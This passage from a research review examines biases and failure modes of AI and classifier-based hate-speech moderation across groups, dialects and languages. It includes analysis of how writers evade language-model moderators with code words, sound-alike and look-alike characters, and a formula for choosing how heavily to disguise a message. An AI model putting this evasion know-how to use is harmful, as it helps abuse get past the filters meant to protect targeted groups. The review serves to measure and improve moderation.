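The same definition made Hy4 worse at protecting immigrants. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It missed 13 attacks that it had caught without the definition, and its outputs gave as the reason that the definition did not list immigrants. The result shows that an incomplete list can remove protection that a model would otherwise give. Wang and Song conclude more broadly that models follow a definition's omissions more strictly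 than its inclusions, but they base this on one model's treatment of one group.

Wang and Song also argue that sending low-confidence decisions to human reviewers would not solve the problem, because the models were about as confident in their errors about women as in their other errors. This seems too pessimistic, since if reviewers corrected half of the errors about every group, the gap in percentage points would also halve. The approach would work better for GLM and DeepSeek, whose confidence was usually lower when they were wrong, than for MiniMax, which reported a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84 percent of its errors.

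A model's political leanings are another possible cause of uneven protection. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models to adopt different political personas before judging hate speech. The personas had a modest effect compared with model size and the group under attack.

### Guard models and model judges

Guard models, which developers fine-tune for moderation, also protect some groups better than others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 on a collection from an earlier project, HateBench. The collection contains 7,838 texts about 34 groups, all written by language models and labelled by people.

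| Basis of the attack | Share of hateful texts found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Origin | 82.7% | 93.4% |
| Disability | 81.2% | 89.4% |
| Race | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| Gender | 77.3% | 92.4% |
| Sexuality | 73.0% | 84.4% |

Llama Guard 3 missed 27 percent of the hateful texts about sexuality and 15 percent of those about religion. Within these categories, its F1 score was highest for Christians, at 93 percent, and lowest for straight people, at 64 percent. It was also low for men, at 74 percent. The model therefore did not consistently protect dominant groups better than marginalised ones.

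Unlike HateCheck's templates, these texts differ from group to group, so the texts about some groups may just have been harder to classify. F1 also tends to be lower when few of the texts about a group are hateful, which could explain part of the result for straight people.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, checked a general language model, GPT-5-mini, against the human labels in the same collection because they wanted to use it in place of human annotators for a new set of texts. Its F1 was 96 percent for Christians and 92 percent for men, but only 75 percent for Asian people and 76 percent for Black people. GPT-5-mini and Llama Guard 3 both did well on texts about Christians, but their results for men were 18 points apart, so an operator can't assume that different models will do poorly on the same groups.

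GPT-5-mini's errors were mostly false positives. It labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Researchers who use such a model to label training data or evaluate other classifiers would pass on these errors, as earlier researchers passed on the mistakes of crowd workers.

Becker and colleagues also repeated HateBench's comparison of older classifiers and moderation APIs. All but one wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about this group but wrongly flagged 508, including one whose author was glad to be gay. The original study had not found this problem. Becker's team attributes the difference to its thresholds, which it chose to maximise F1 across all groups. A threshold chosen this way can work very badly for one group. The texts may also have differed. Perspective flagged 595 texts about gay people, but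 the team's machine-written collection had only 486 per group, so the flagged texts probably came from the human-written comments that the team also tested.

More balanced training data may help. Zhang and colleagues had eight language models write hateful and harmless texts about 34 groups in the voices of invented people, then selected 67,000 texts that covered the groups about equally. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on these texts raised its average F1 on four other datasets from 71 to 78 percent. When detection was weak for a group, training on all the groups worked better than training on that group alone. This extends the finding by Yoder and colleagues that training on attacks against one group can help a classifier detect attacks against similar groups.

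### Reclaimed slurs and replies to hate

Wang and Song found that differences between groups in false positives mostly disappeared once they compared identical sentence templates. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the harmless texts about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. On identical templates, the gap was 3.6 points, with a range of uncertainty that extended almost to zero. The gap shrank mainly because 8 of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people were friendly uses of reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

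Wang and Song call the original gap an effect of the benchmark's composition. That describes the test accurately, but the errors can still do harm, since a Black user can lose a friendly post even if the model treats sentences that differ only in the group named equally. An identity-swap test can't include reclaimed slurs, because a slur for Black people has no equivalent for immigrants or disabled people. It therefore leaves out a kind of harmless speech that some groups use and others don't.

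The language models differ in how much a slur affects their scores. Fasching and Lelkes tested sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". With slurs for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14, well below its threshold for flagging a text. The researchers treat these sentences as implicit hate, which is reasonable if the writer is outside the group. But neither system received any information about the writer, and Claude's score would be a mistake if a member of the group wrote the same words affectionately.

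Hartmann and colleagues investigated the causes of false positives more directly. They randomly sampled 928 of these errors from two of their collections and used SHAP to estimate how much each word contributed to the score. Two of the researchers then assigned each error to a category. The table gives the main categories as a percentage of each service's false positives.

| Type of harmless text | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
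|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 18 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Descriptive statement | 16 | 35 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Text containing a slur | 16 | 5 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| Counter-speech | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Dialect | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Reclaimed slur | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

Dialect and reclaimed slurs together account for between 1 and 17 percent of the errors. These are shares of the errors rather than error rates, so they depend on how many texts of each kind the two collections contained. One of the collections, ToxiGen, is partly machine-written and probably contains little AAE. None of Perspective's errors involved reclaimed slurs, but it had wrongly flagged 72 percent of them on HateCheck, so the zero more likely reflects a shortage of such texts than an ability to recognise them.

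Progress is clearer on counter-speech. Perspective had wrongly flagged 84 percent of HateCheck's replies that quoted hate to condemn it. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax wrongly flagged 16 percent of them, with errors spread evenly across the target groups. It often identified the text as a quotation but flagged it anyway because of the quoted words.

Not every recent system has improved as much. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested a small guard model from 2025, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, on HateCheck. The model flagged 52 percent of the reclaimed slurs and about two thirds of the counter-speech. However, its developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, so it would not always classify a text it flags as unsafe as hateful.

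### Swearing and African American English

A direct test of dialect bias would give a language-model moderator harmless posts in AAE and in White-aligned English and compare the false positive rates. Neither Fasching and Lelkes nor Wang and Song included AAE. Hartmann's "dialect" category shows that commercial services still make such mistakes, but does not measure how often they flag harmless AAE. Ghimire's 2025 comparison used AAE tweets but tested toxic-bert, an older type of classifier.

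Tests of swearing offer indirect evidence of dialect bias, since part of the dialect gap in older classifiers came from swear words in AAE tweets. In *Profanity as a cue* (March 2026), Ye, Song and colleagues tested whether Perspective, Llama Guard 3 and four general language models with 8 to 14 billion parameters mistake swearing for hate. In one experiment, they replaced the swear words in HateCheck's texts with a blank. Accuracy on harmless texts rose sharply, often to nearly 100 percent, so the swear words had caused many of the false positives. Accuracy on hateful texts fell because the models had also relied on swearing to recognise hate.

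Perspective changed the most, which is consistent with its toxicity score covering rudeness as well as hate. Llama Guard 3 changed less than the general models, probably because its developers trained it for moderation.

Ye and colleagues also added a swear word to the end of harmless texts that had none. Accuracy dropped for all the models, and the larger ones tended to do worse. This experiment is less convincing because HateCheck's harmless texts include neutral statements such as "I live with two [group]", and a swear word after such a sentence can make it sound like a complaint about the group. Some of the new "errors" may therefore have been reasonable classifications.

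Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the errors caused by added swear words in larger models but often increased them in smaller ones. A site that uses a small model to save money could therefore get more of these errors by asking it to reason first.

If general models treat swearing as a sign of hate, they will probably flag friendly AAE posts that contain swearing. But Ye and colleagues did not test AAE, and the swearing experiments by Harris and colleagues suggest that many false positives on AAE have other causes, so a model that learned to ignore harmless swearing could still misread other AAE vocabulary.

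Studies of how chatbots respond to AAE writers have found mixed results. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave two open models the same tasks with different introductions. Some introductions stated that the user was a Black man, and others were in AAE without mentioning race. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but almost never refused a request in AAE. Their replies to the AAE requests were also less cautious and more negative, particularly on politics and religion.

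Haq and Saldías suggest that safety training has made the models react more to explicit words for identity than to dialect. If that also held for moderation, a model would be more likely to flag "I am a Black man" than a post in AAE. The experiment is a weak basis for this prediction because answering a request is a different task from judging a post, and because the AAE condition used a single invented instruction that began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The result could depend on that instruction rather than on AAE in general.

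Other studies that Haq and Saldías review suggest the opposite risk. Hofmann and colleagues found that models generated positive descriptions of African Americans when a prompt named their race, but negative judgements of people who wrote in AAE. Deas and colleagues found that AAE makes up less than 0.2 percent of the documents in major training collections, partly because automatic quality and toxicity filters remove it. They also found that language models often distort the feelings expressed in AAE texts. Mire and colleagues found that reward models, which developers use to train chatbots to give answers people prefer, were on average 4 percent less accurate on AAE texts.

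Filtering training data for toxicity can carry old errors into new systems. If a filter wrongly removes AAE, the language model is trained on fewer examples of the dialect's ordinary use. This is good reason to expect a dialect gap in language-model moderators, but it doesn't show how large the gap is or whether fine-tuning for moderation removes it.

### Better models can leave some languages behind

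*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested whether such gaps shrink as models become more capable, but across languages rather than dialects. Two of its three authors, Sabadin and Harding, co-founded the safety company Tuteliq, and the third, Kingston, advises it. The paper argues that software should recognise harmful behaviour instead of harmful words, an approach Tuteliq is developing. It did not test any of the company's products, and its authors released their code and results.

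They ran five open systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. The systems were a list of offensive words, a trained toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard, a guard model trained in 17 languages. They compared implicit hate, which contains no slurs or swearing, with harmless text that resembles hate, such as counter-speech. The table shows the percentage of harmless texts each guard model flagged in three languages, then the percentage of implicit hate it missed, with the AUC in brackets.

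| Language | Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41 / 15 (0.73) | 26 / 9 (0.84) | 61 / 1 (0.87) |
| Arabic | 43 / 50 (0.55) | 29 / 63 (0.59) | 69 / 16 (0.59) |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 23 / 72 (0.54) | 20 / 77 (0.54) | 57 / 40 (0.54) |

In English and eight other languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both larger models. Arabic and Hindi fell further behind because their average stayed close to 0.5, the level of chance, even though PolyGuard had been trained on both languages. The larger Qwen3Guard also missed more of the implicit hate in these two languages than the small one did.

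PolyGuard showed both kinds of unfairness in Arabic. It flagged a larger share of harmless texts in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more implicit hate there than in any language except Hindi. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because the model's scores barely separated the hateful texts from the harmless ones.

The study also compared the systems with individual native speakers who had labelled the same texts. The systems fell clearly short in 51 of 55 combinations of system and language. The study concludes that all five systems judge mainly by the form of a text and not by what it does. This description fits the word list and the toxicity classifier well, since both were close to chance even in English. It fits the larger guard models less well, since they had an AUC of at least 0.77 in nine languages. The English comparison is unusually strict because HateCheck's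 creators had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed most.

The paper tests only its criticism of existing systems. It offers no evidence that software designed to recognise behaviour would treat languages more evenly, and its authors acknowledge that suitable tests do not yet exist. It does not test AAE and relies on earlier studies for its claims about dialect. The differences between languages come partly from the texts, because native speakers wrote separate examples for each language instead of translating one set.

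All three guard models flagged fewer harmless texts in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed between 40 and 77 percent of the implicit hate in Hindi. Checking only for false positives would therefore give the false impression that the models treated Hindi speakers best.

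## Language models as moderators: altered spelling, 2023–2026

Large language models can read most of the misspellings that defeated classifiers between 2017 and 2020, at least in English. They have more trouble with ordinary words that people use as code, and with disguises that rely on the sound or shape of Chinese characters.

### Why large models read familiar misspellings

Large language models split unfamiliar words into fragments, as BERT does, but they train on far more web text, where people have long replaced letters with digits and symbols. A model trained on many examples of a respelled word in the same contexts as the original can learn that the two mean the same thing. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a study of how language models handle scrambled words, reviews earlier tests and names GPT-4 as the most robust model, nearly as resilient to misspelling as people are.

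Smaller trained classifiers are still vulnerable to altered spelling. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) tested two of them on 3,000 tweets with random alterations. Changes to individual characters hurt performance the most, while swapping in slang had almost no effect.

### How much algospeak a model can take

"Algospeak" is wording that people alter to get past automatic moderation while keeping it clear to readers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock measured how far writers can alter a message before language models stop detecting it in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (May 2026). They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and had GPT-4o pick the words that most influenced its verdict on each. A researcher then altered up to five of these words, starting with the most influential. Repeating this for seven kinds of change produced 700 versions. Seven models, including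 Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, judged each version three times, and the majority verdict counted.

For each model and kind of change, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve:

Share of statements detected = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − d₀)))

Here d is the number of altered words, k sets how steeply detection falls, and d₀ is the number of altered words at which half the statements escape detection. The table summarises d₀ across the seven models.

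| Kind of change | Lowest d₀ | Median d₀ | Models with d₀ above five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling that is not a word | 4.7 | Above 5 | 6 of 7 |
| Sound-alike spelling | 4.4 | Above 5 | 5 of 7 |
| Abbreviation | 3.6 | 4.6 | 1 of 7 |
| Paraphrase | 3.4 | 4.3 | 2 of 7 |
| Misspelling that forms another word | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1 of 7 |
| Emoji | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2 of 7 |
| Code word | 1.7 | 2.2 | None |

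Familiar respellings had little effect on the models. GPT-4o mini still flagged more than 80 percent of the statements when five words were misspelled. Replacing about two words with code words, which are existing words given a new meaning, made a typical model miss half the statements. The paper gives two different thresholds for GPT-4o mini, 2.7 and 3.7 code words, but the median across models is the same with either.

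The curve fitted the misspelling results poorly, which Fillies and colleagues take as a sign that detection was highly variable. A simpler explanation is that detection hardly fell, so there was little decline to fit. GPT-4o mini's results typically lay only about 5 percentage points from the curve.

The experiment's results may not apply to hate speech. A model can recognise a sentence about masks and oxygen from the words that remain, but a short racist post may contain no other clue once its author has replaced the slur. The experiment also could not show whether models wrongly flag harmless posts with odd spelling, because all 20 sentences were misinformation.

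The order of difficulty is similar in real posts, however. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find coded language, hateful or not, in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. When given no description of the possible disguises, GPT-5.4 recognised 80 percent of the posts with altered spelling, 65 percent of those with sound-alikes, and 56 percent of those that gave existing words or signs a new meaning.

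A model can miss a respelled text for reasons other than the spelling. In Wang and Song's test, one model missed attacks on women whether they were respelled or spelled normally.

### What a heavier disguise costs the writer

Someone who wants a large audience can't use a disguise that few readers understand. Fillies and colleagues describe this trade-off as a choice of how many words to alter in order to maximise:

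Undetected reach = share of readers who understand × (1 − share of messages detected)

Suppose that with one code word, 90 percent of readers understand the message and 20 percent of such messages escape detection, for a reach of 0.18 (the product of the two shares). With three code words, 50 percent understand and 60 percent escape, for a reach of 0.30. With five, 10 percent understand and 90 percent escape, for a reach of 0.09, so this writer does best with three.

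The researchers tested understanding by asking the same seven models, rather than people, to restore the original words. GPT-4o mini restored a single code word in only 40 percent of cases, yet it took about three code words to make it miss half the statements. The model evidently flagged some messages it could not fully decode.

Human readers may do much better than the models because they may already know the code. Fillies and colleagues point out that people with shared references can understand more heavily disguised text. A closed group could therefore hide its messages from a filter while its members still read them easily, although newcomers would struggle.

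### Sound-alikes and look-alikes in Chinese

Because many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, a writer can replace an insult with unrelated characters that sound like it. Each character is written correctly, so there is no visible misspelling to correct.

The first tests replaced characters according to rules. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ToxiCloakCN*, replaced about 30 percent of the characters in each sentence with sound-alikes, which lowered GPT-4o's average F1 from 80 to 73 percent. Replacements had even less effect on a model trained to moderate Chinese chats. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) reports that the model's score rose slightly when similar-sounding or similar-looking characters replaced the originals, but fell by 9.6 percent when 30 percent of the characters were missing.

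Real users alter words in more ways than these rules cover. For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 comments from the Chinese platform RedNote that contained sound-alike replacements. Half were offensive, and half were harmless wordplay or typing errors. The best model, o3-mini, had an F1 of 67 percent and missed 46 percent of the offensive comments. GPT-4o missed 56 percent but wrongly flagged only 6 of the 250 harmless ones.

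Results depended heavily on the script of the replacement characters. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 89 percent when Latin letters replaced the original characters, but 57 percent when other Chinese characters did. Models did worse when asked to reason step by step, and the share of offensive comments that GPT-4o found fell from 44 to 37 percent. In one case, GPT-4o mistook a disguised insult for a remark about a building, and its reasoning only justified that literal reading.

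Writers can also alter a character's shape. For a September 2026 test in *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split characters into their visible parts or replaced parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. They compared the decisions of 12 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the original and altered versions of each text. The alterations raised the false negative rate by 6.1 percentage points and the false positive rate by 4.7. Lowering the threshold to catch the extra misses would therefore raise the false positive rate further.

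The models' decisions also became erratic. Only 76 percent of the correct decisions stayed correct after the alteration, yet overall accuracy fell by just 5 points, so many wrong decisions must have become right. Two annotators identified 99 percent of the same altered characters, even without the surrounding sentence. The researchers had deliberately kept only legible alterations, but the result shows that altered spelling can confuse a model while barely affecting how easily people can read the text.

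### How common disguise is in real posts

In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 620,045 posts from gaming communities on Weibo and Reddit, focusing on romance games made mainly for women. They used language models to find toxic posts and the words that made them toxic. The table shows how many of the distinct toxic expressions in the romance-game communities used each kind of variation.

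| Kind of variation | Weibo | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.5% | 16.2% |
| Abbreviations | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Substituted characters | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Emoji | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Any of these | 39.9% | 22.8% |

Spelling changes in the narrow sense make up a small part of the variation, especially on Reddit, so a program that only corrects spelling would leave most of it unchanged.

The 40 percent figure counts each distinct expression once, however often people used it. Of the 24,311 toxic Weibo posts, 16,700 (69 percent) used at least one kind of variation. Not all of this is evasion, since people also use slang to show that they belong to a group. The models missed about a fifth of the toxic posts in a hand-labelled sample, so the count probably leaves out the best-disguised posts. The results come from a few fan communities and may not apply to hate speech elsewhere.

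### Restoring the text before judging it

The least demanding defence is a set of fixed rules that normalise a text before it reaches the classifier. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose rules replace look-alike foreign letters, repair spacing, remove repeated characters and turn digits back into letters. Without these rules, six kinds of alteration lowered the classifier's average score by about 9 points and changed 8.7 percent of its decisions. Normalising the text recovered 6.9 points and cut the changed decisions to 3.0 percent. The test was favourable because the developers had themselves made the alterations that the rules reversed. Fixed rules can't decode slang or code words, and they may also rewrite harmless dialect spellings.

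A word list can help with Chinese sound-alikes, but only if something checks the context. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, first mark every word or phrase that sounds like a toxic term on their list. For each one, they then use a language model to calculate:

Difference = log P(sentence as written) − log P(sentence with the listed term restored)

If the difference is negative, the restored sentence is more probable. The program makes the replacement with the strongest evidence, recalculates the rest and repeats.

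Without this check, about 10 percent of replacements on one dataset were correct, because so many harmless words sound like insults. The check raised this to 90 percent but reduced the share of disguised characters restored from 78 to 64 percent. On a second dataset, 86 percent of replacements were correct even without the check. Prompting GPT-4o to restore the disguised words gave an F1 of 10 percent on the first dataset, compared with 75 percent for the full method.

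Precision would be lower in an ordinary stream of posts, where disguised insults are much rarer than in these collections. The method also recognises only terms on its list, so someone has to add new ones. Ma and colleagues want people to review every flagged post, and they refuse to let government agencies use the method. Chinese users also use sound-alikes to get round censorship, so a program that exposes disguised abuse could also expose other forbidden speech.

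### Giving the model more help

In Guo's test, adding a text's pronunciation in Latin letters to the prompt raised the share of offensive comments that GPT-4o found from 44 to 50 percent, while false positives rose from 6 to 9 out of 250. In earlier tests by Xiao and colleagues, the technique raised GPT-4o's average F1 from 73 to 74 percent on sound-alike text but lowered it from 80 to 76 percent on unaltered text, though they concluded that it made every model worse. A site might therefore do best to add pronunciation only when a post looks disguised.

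Operators can also describe the possible disguises in the prompt. When Firoozfar and colleagues listed 11 kinds, the share of coded expressions that GPT-5.4 found rose from 48 to 62 percent, but its precision fell from 79 to 71 percent. The changes were smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An incomplete list could be worse than none, since two of four older lists lowered the accuracy of all three models tested. The full list also helped with Chinese reviews, but GPT-5.4 still found only 36 percent of the coded expressions, up from 12 percent.

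Firoozfar and colleagues warn against removing posts automatically on this basis. Vulnerable people use coded language to discuss sensitive subjects, and recognising a code doesn't show that the message is hateful.

Example posts from the community being moderated may help language models handle slang. Zhang and colleagues gave models a definition of toxicity and five example posts. DeepSeek-V3 detected 80 percent of the toxic Weibo posts, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's moderation service, which covers a different set of harms. But GPT-4o detected only 40 percent with the same kind of prompt, so good examples are not enough if the model is unsuitable.

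Training on altered text produced the largest measured gain. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, trained XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, on ordinary Korean sentences. Its F1 was 95 percent on unaltered text but 54 percent on text that combined two to four kinds of alteration. When they trained it on altered sentences instead, these scores rose to 96 and 90 percent. The researchers altered both harmless and toxic sentences, but they used the same rules for training and testing, so the classifier may do worse on disguises that users invent later.

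## What the errors mean for using these tools

Most reported scores come from collections in which hateful texts are far more common than on real sites. When nearly all posts are harmless, even a classifier with low error rates can produce more wrong flags than right ones. The harm from wrong flags depends on whether the site deletes the flagged posts, shows them to a moderator or only counts them.

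### Why most flags can be wrong

In their audit of commercial moderation APIs, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective had a false positive rate of 3.3 percent and a false negative rate of 20.9 percent on Civil Comments, which they had balanced so that half the comments were toxic. Suppose a site gets the same error rates on 100,000 posts, of which 1 percent are toxic:

Toxic posts correctly flagged = 1,000 × (1 − 0.209) = 791

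Harmless posts wrongly flagged = 99,000 × 0.033 = 3,267

Precision = 791 / (791 + 3,267) = 19 percent

About four in five flags are wrong, although the classifier labels more than 96 percent of the posts correctly. The table shows the same calculation for other base rates.

| Share of posts that are toxic | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39,550 | 1,650 | 96% |
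| 10% | 7,910 | 2,970 | 73% |
| 1% | 791 | 3,267 | 19% |
| 0.2% | 158 | 3,293 | 5% |

To reach 90 percent precision when 1 percent of posts are toxic, without missing more toxic posts, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about 9 in 10,000 harmless posts.

Error rates also vary between sets of texts. Perspective wrongly flagged 42.3 percent of the harmless posts in HateXplain, and at that rate fewer than 2 percent of the flags in the example would be right. That rate is too high for most sites, since everyday posts about meals or football are probably much easier to classify than HateXplain's harmless posts. For the same reason, even a rate of 3.3 percent may be too high for some sites. A site's operators can learn its error rate only by testing the classifier on the site's own posts.

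Published error figures are easy to misread when it is unclear which posts they cover. EFF, an American digital rights organisation, cites leaked documents as showing that Meta's terrorism detectors "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77 percent of the deletions were wrong, not that 77 percent of all harmless Arabic posts were deleted. Most deletions could be wrong even if the software deleted only a tiny share of harmless posts.

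### A representative day of Twitter

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on a random sample of real posts. They took the roughly 375 million tweets posted on September 21, 2022, and drew 20,000 for each of eight languages and each of four countries where Twitter users write mainly in English. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7 percent of the tweets were hateful, from 0.2 percent in Kenya to 1.7 percent in India. Tweets that were only offensive outnumbered hateful ones everywhere, by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese.

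The researchers tested Perspective's "identity attack" score, popular open classifiers for each language, and two small language models. They measured average precision, which averages a classifier's precision over all levels of recall. Across models and languages, it was 87 percent on HateCheck's test sentences, 40 percent on academic datasets and 9 percent on the random tweets. Perspective scored highest on the English tweets, at 10 percent, compared with 59 percent on English academic datasets.

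These figures exaggerate how much worse the classifiers were at recognising hate, because average precision depends on the share of texts that are hateful. A program that ranked texts at random would score about 69 percent on the English HateCheck, where most texts are hateful, but only 0.4 percent on the English tweets.

Still, the rarity of hate doesn't explain the whole drop. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that catching more than 80 percent of the hateful tweets would mean flagging at least 10 percent of all tweets. Almost none of the flagged tweets would be hateful, so the false positive rate would be around 10 percent, about three times Perspective's rate on Civil Comments at a similar level of recall. However, the two tests used different definitions, since Civil Comments measures toxicity rather than hate.

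Swearing and insults caused many of the false positives. On average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Other high-scoring tweets quoted hate speech. One, for example, asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

Attacks on political groups made up a disproportionate share of the missed tweets in 10 of the 12 samples. Tonneau and colleagues counted statements such as "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, but many hate speech rules don't protect political groups. A site with a narrower rule would count fewer of these tweets as misses. The classifiers did better in places where academic datasets covered the groups that people attacked (a correlation of 0.76), but the amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance.

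The results come from one day on one platform, and the Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets. The language models had 8 billion parameters each and date from 2024, so their low scores don't show how well a large current model would do.

### Deleting posts or sending them to reviewers

If the site in the example deletes every flagged post, it removes 3,267 harmless posts and leaves 209 toxic ones up. Jigsaw itself discouraged this use of Perspective because its models make mistakes.

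If the site sends the flagged posts to moderators instead, a wrong flag mainly wastes their time. The moderators read 4,058 posts and find 791 toxic ones, compared with about 41 in the same number of randomly chosen posts. A tool with 19 percent precision is therefore far too imprecise to delete posts automatically, but it is useful for choosing which posts people should read first.

Human review doesn't necessarily remove a dialect gap. Suppose the classifier flags 6.6 percent of harmless AAE posts and 3.3 percent of other harmless posts, and moderators confirm one wrong flag in ten. The site then removes 0.66 percent of harmless AAE posts and 0.33 percent of the others. Review prevents most of the wrongful removals, but harmless AAE posts are still removed twice as often. If moderators also misread AAE and confirm two in ten wrong flags on it, those posts are removed four times as often.

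A 2024 field study of a neighbourhood-based social network suggests that people and software can make the same mistakes. It examined posts in which users described their own experiences of racism. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including then-recent language models, disproportionately flagged these posts as toxic, and so did human users. In a follow-up experiment, seeing such posts suppressed gave Black Americans a worse view of the online community. The finding about human users may not apply to trained moderators, but it is a reason to test moderators' decisions as well as the software's.

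Human review is also expensive on a large platform. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that reviewing 10 percent of one day's English tweets would mean reading 5.1 million tweets. If a moderator can read 1,000 tweets a day, the job would take 5,100 people, and only about one in 30 of the tweets they read would be hateful. Reviewing 1 percent of tweets would catch only 20 to 40 percent of the hateful ones in most of the languages and countries studied.

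### The case for automation

Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter. Reading just 100 billion of them in that time would take more than a million people, each reading 1,000 a day. Without software, a platform would have to rely mostly on users' reports, which usually come after someone has already seen the abuse.

Software can also act before a post appears. Perspective took about a tenth of a second to score a comment, fast enough for a site to ask the writer to reconsider it before posting. Tonneau and colleagues cite research showing that such prompts can reduce hate speech. A wrong flag then briefly annoys the writer but doesn't delete the post, so prompts can work with much lower precision than automatic deletion requires.

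Automation can also spare moderators some distressing work. Hartmann and colleagues' audit cites reports of outsourced moderators who earn as little as $1.80 an hour and suffer severe mental health problems. EFF points out that the people who train AI moderation systems face similar conditions, so automation shifts some of the harm to them. But one label can help a classifier judge many later posts, while a moderator's decision usually applies to only one post.

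An automated system should be compared with the people who would otherwise do the work, who also make mistakes. A system that makes fewer mistakes overall is an improvement, even if its remaining mistakes fall more heavily on some groups. Whether those groups are better off depends on whether mistakes affecting them become more or less frequent.

### Measuring how much hate there is

Researchers and companies also use classifiers to estimate how common abuse is. In the example, the classifier flags 4.1 percent of the posts when only 1 percent are toxic. A researcher who knows both error rates can correct the estimate:

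True share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

With the rates in the example, this gives the right answer of 1 percent. But the result is very sensitive to the false positive rate. A researcher who wrongly believed that rate was 2.7 percent would get an estimate of 1.8 percent, and one who believed it was 3.9 percent would get 0.2 percent. For rare kinds of abuse, labelling a random sample by hand may be more reliable than correcting a classifier's count.

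These errors can also distort comparisons between groups. If a classifier wrongly flags 6.6 percent of harmless AAE posts, it will flag 7.3 percent of all posts in an AAE-speaking community where 1 percent are toxic. A researcher who takes the flags at face value would conclude that this community is nearly twice as toxic as another where 1 percent of posts are also toxic but the classifier wrongly flags only 3.3 percent of the harmless ones.

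Hartmann and colleagues give examples of Perspective's uneven measurements. It scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97, and it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text from elsewhere. It also processed only the first 501 characters of each text, so a study of long comments could miss abuse that came after that point. This limit was not in its documentation.

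Companies may also start to undercount attacks in their own measurements. Meta said in March 2026 that it had begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content. If its measuring system makes the same mistakes as its enforcement system, the prevalence figure will leave out the attacks that enforcement misses. Human reviewers would find these omissions by regularly checking a random sample.

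### Filtering the text that trains language models

Developers have also used toxicity classifiers to remove text from the training data of language models. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective in this way, and report that Google and DeepMind did so. A developer with billions of documents can lose 3.3 percent of the harmless ones without much harm if the losses are random, but the losses matter when they fall on language that is already scarce.

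Toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English (AAE), reclaimed slurs and writing about LGBTQ people, according to a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues that Hartmann and colleagues cite. Dodge and colleagues also found in 2021 that filtering removed AAE disproportionately. Hartmann and colleagues argue that models trained on the remaining text are worse at understanding these communities.

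Writers can't appeal when a developer uses a classifier to filter their text out of a dataset. They don't learn that it was discarded, and it stays online, so nobody has a reason to complain.

Developers may also fail to notice the damage if they use the same classifier to grade the finished model. Suppose the classifier labels friendly AAE as toxic and the developers filter it out of the training data. The resulting model rarely writes in AAE, so the classifier flags little of its output and gives it a good safety score. A model that used AAE well would get a worse score. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation and recommend that any tool for measuring toxicity be independent of the systems it grades.

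### Which errors to make equal

A site that wants to treat groups equally has to decide what should be equal. A single threshold applies the same rule to every post but can produce a higher false positive rate for posts in AAE. A separate, higher threshold for AAE could equalise that rate, but the site would miss more abuse in those posts.

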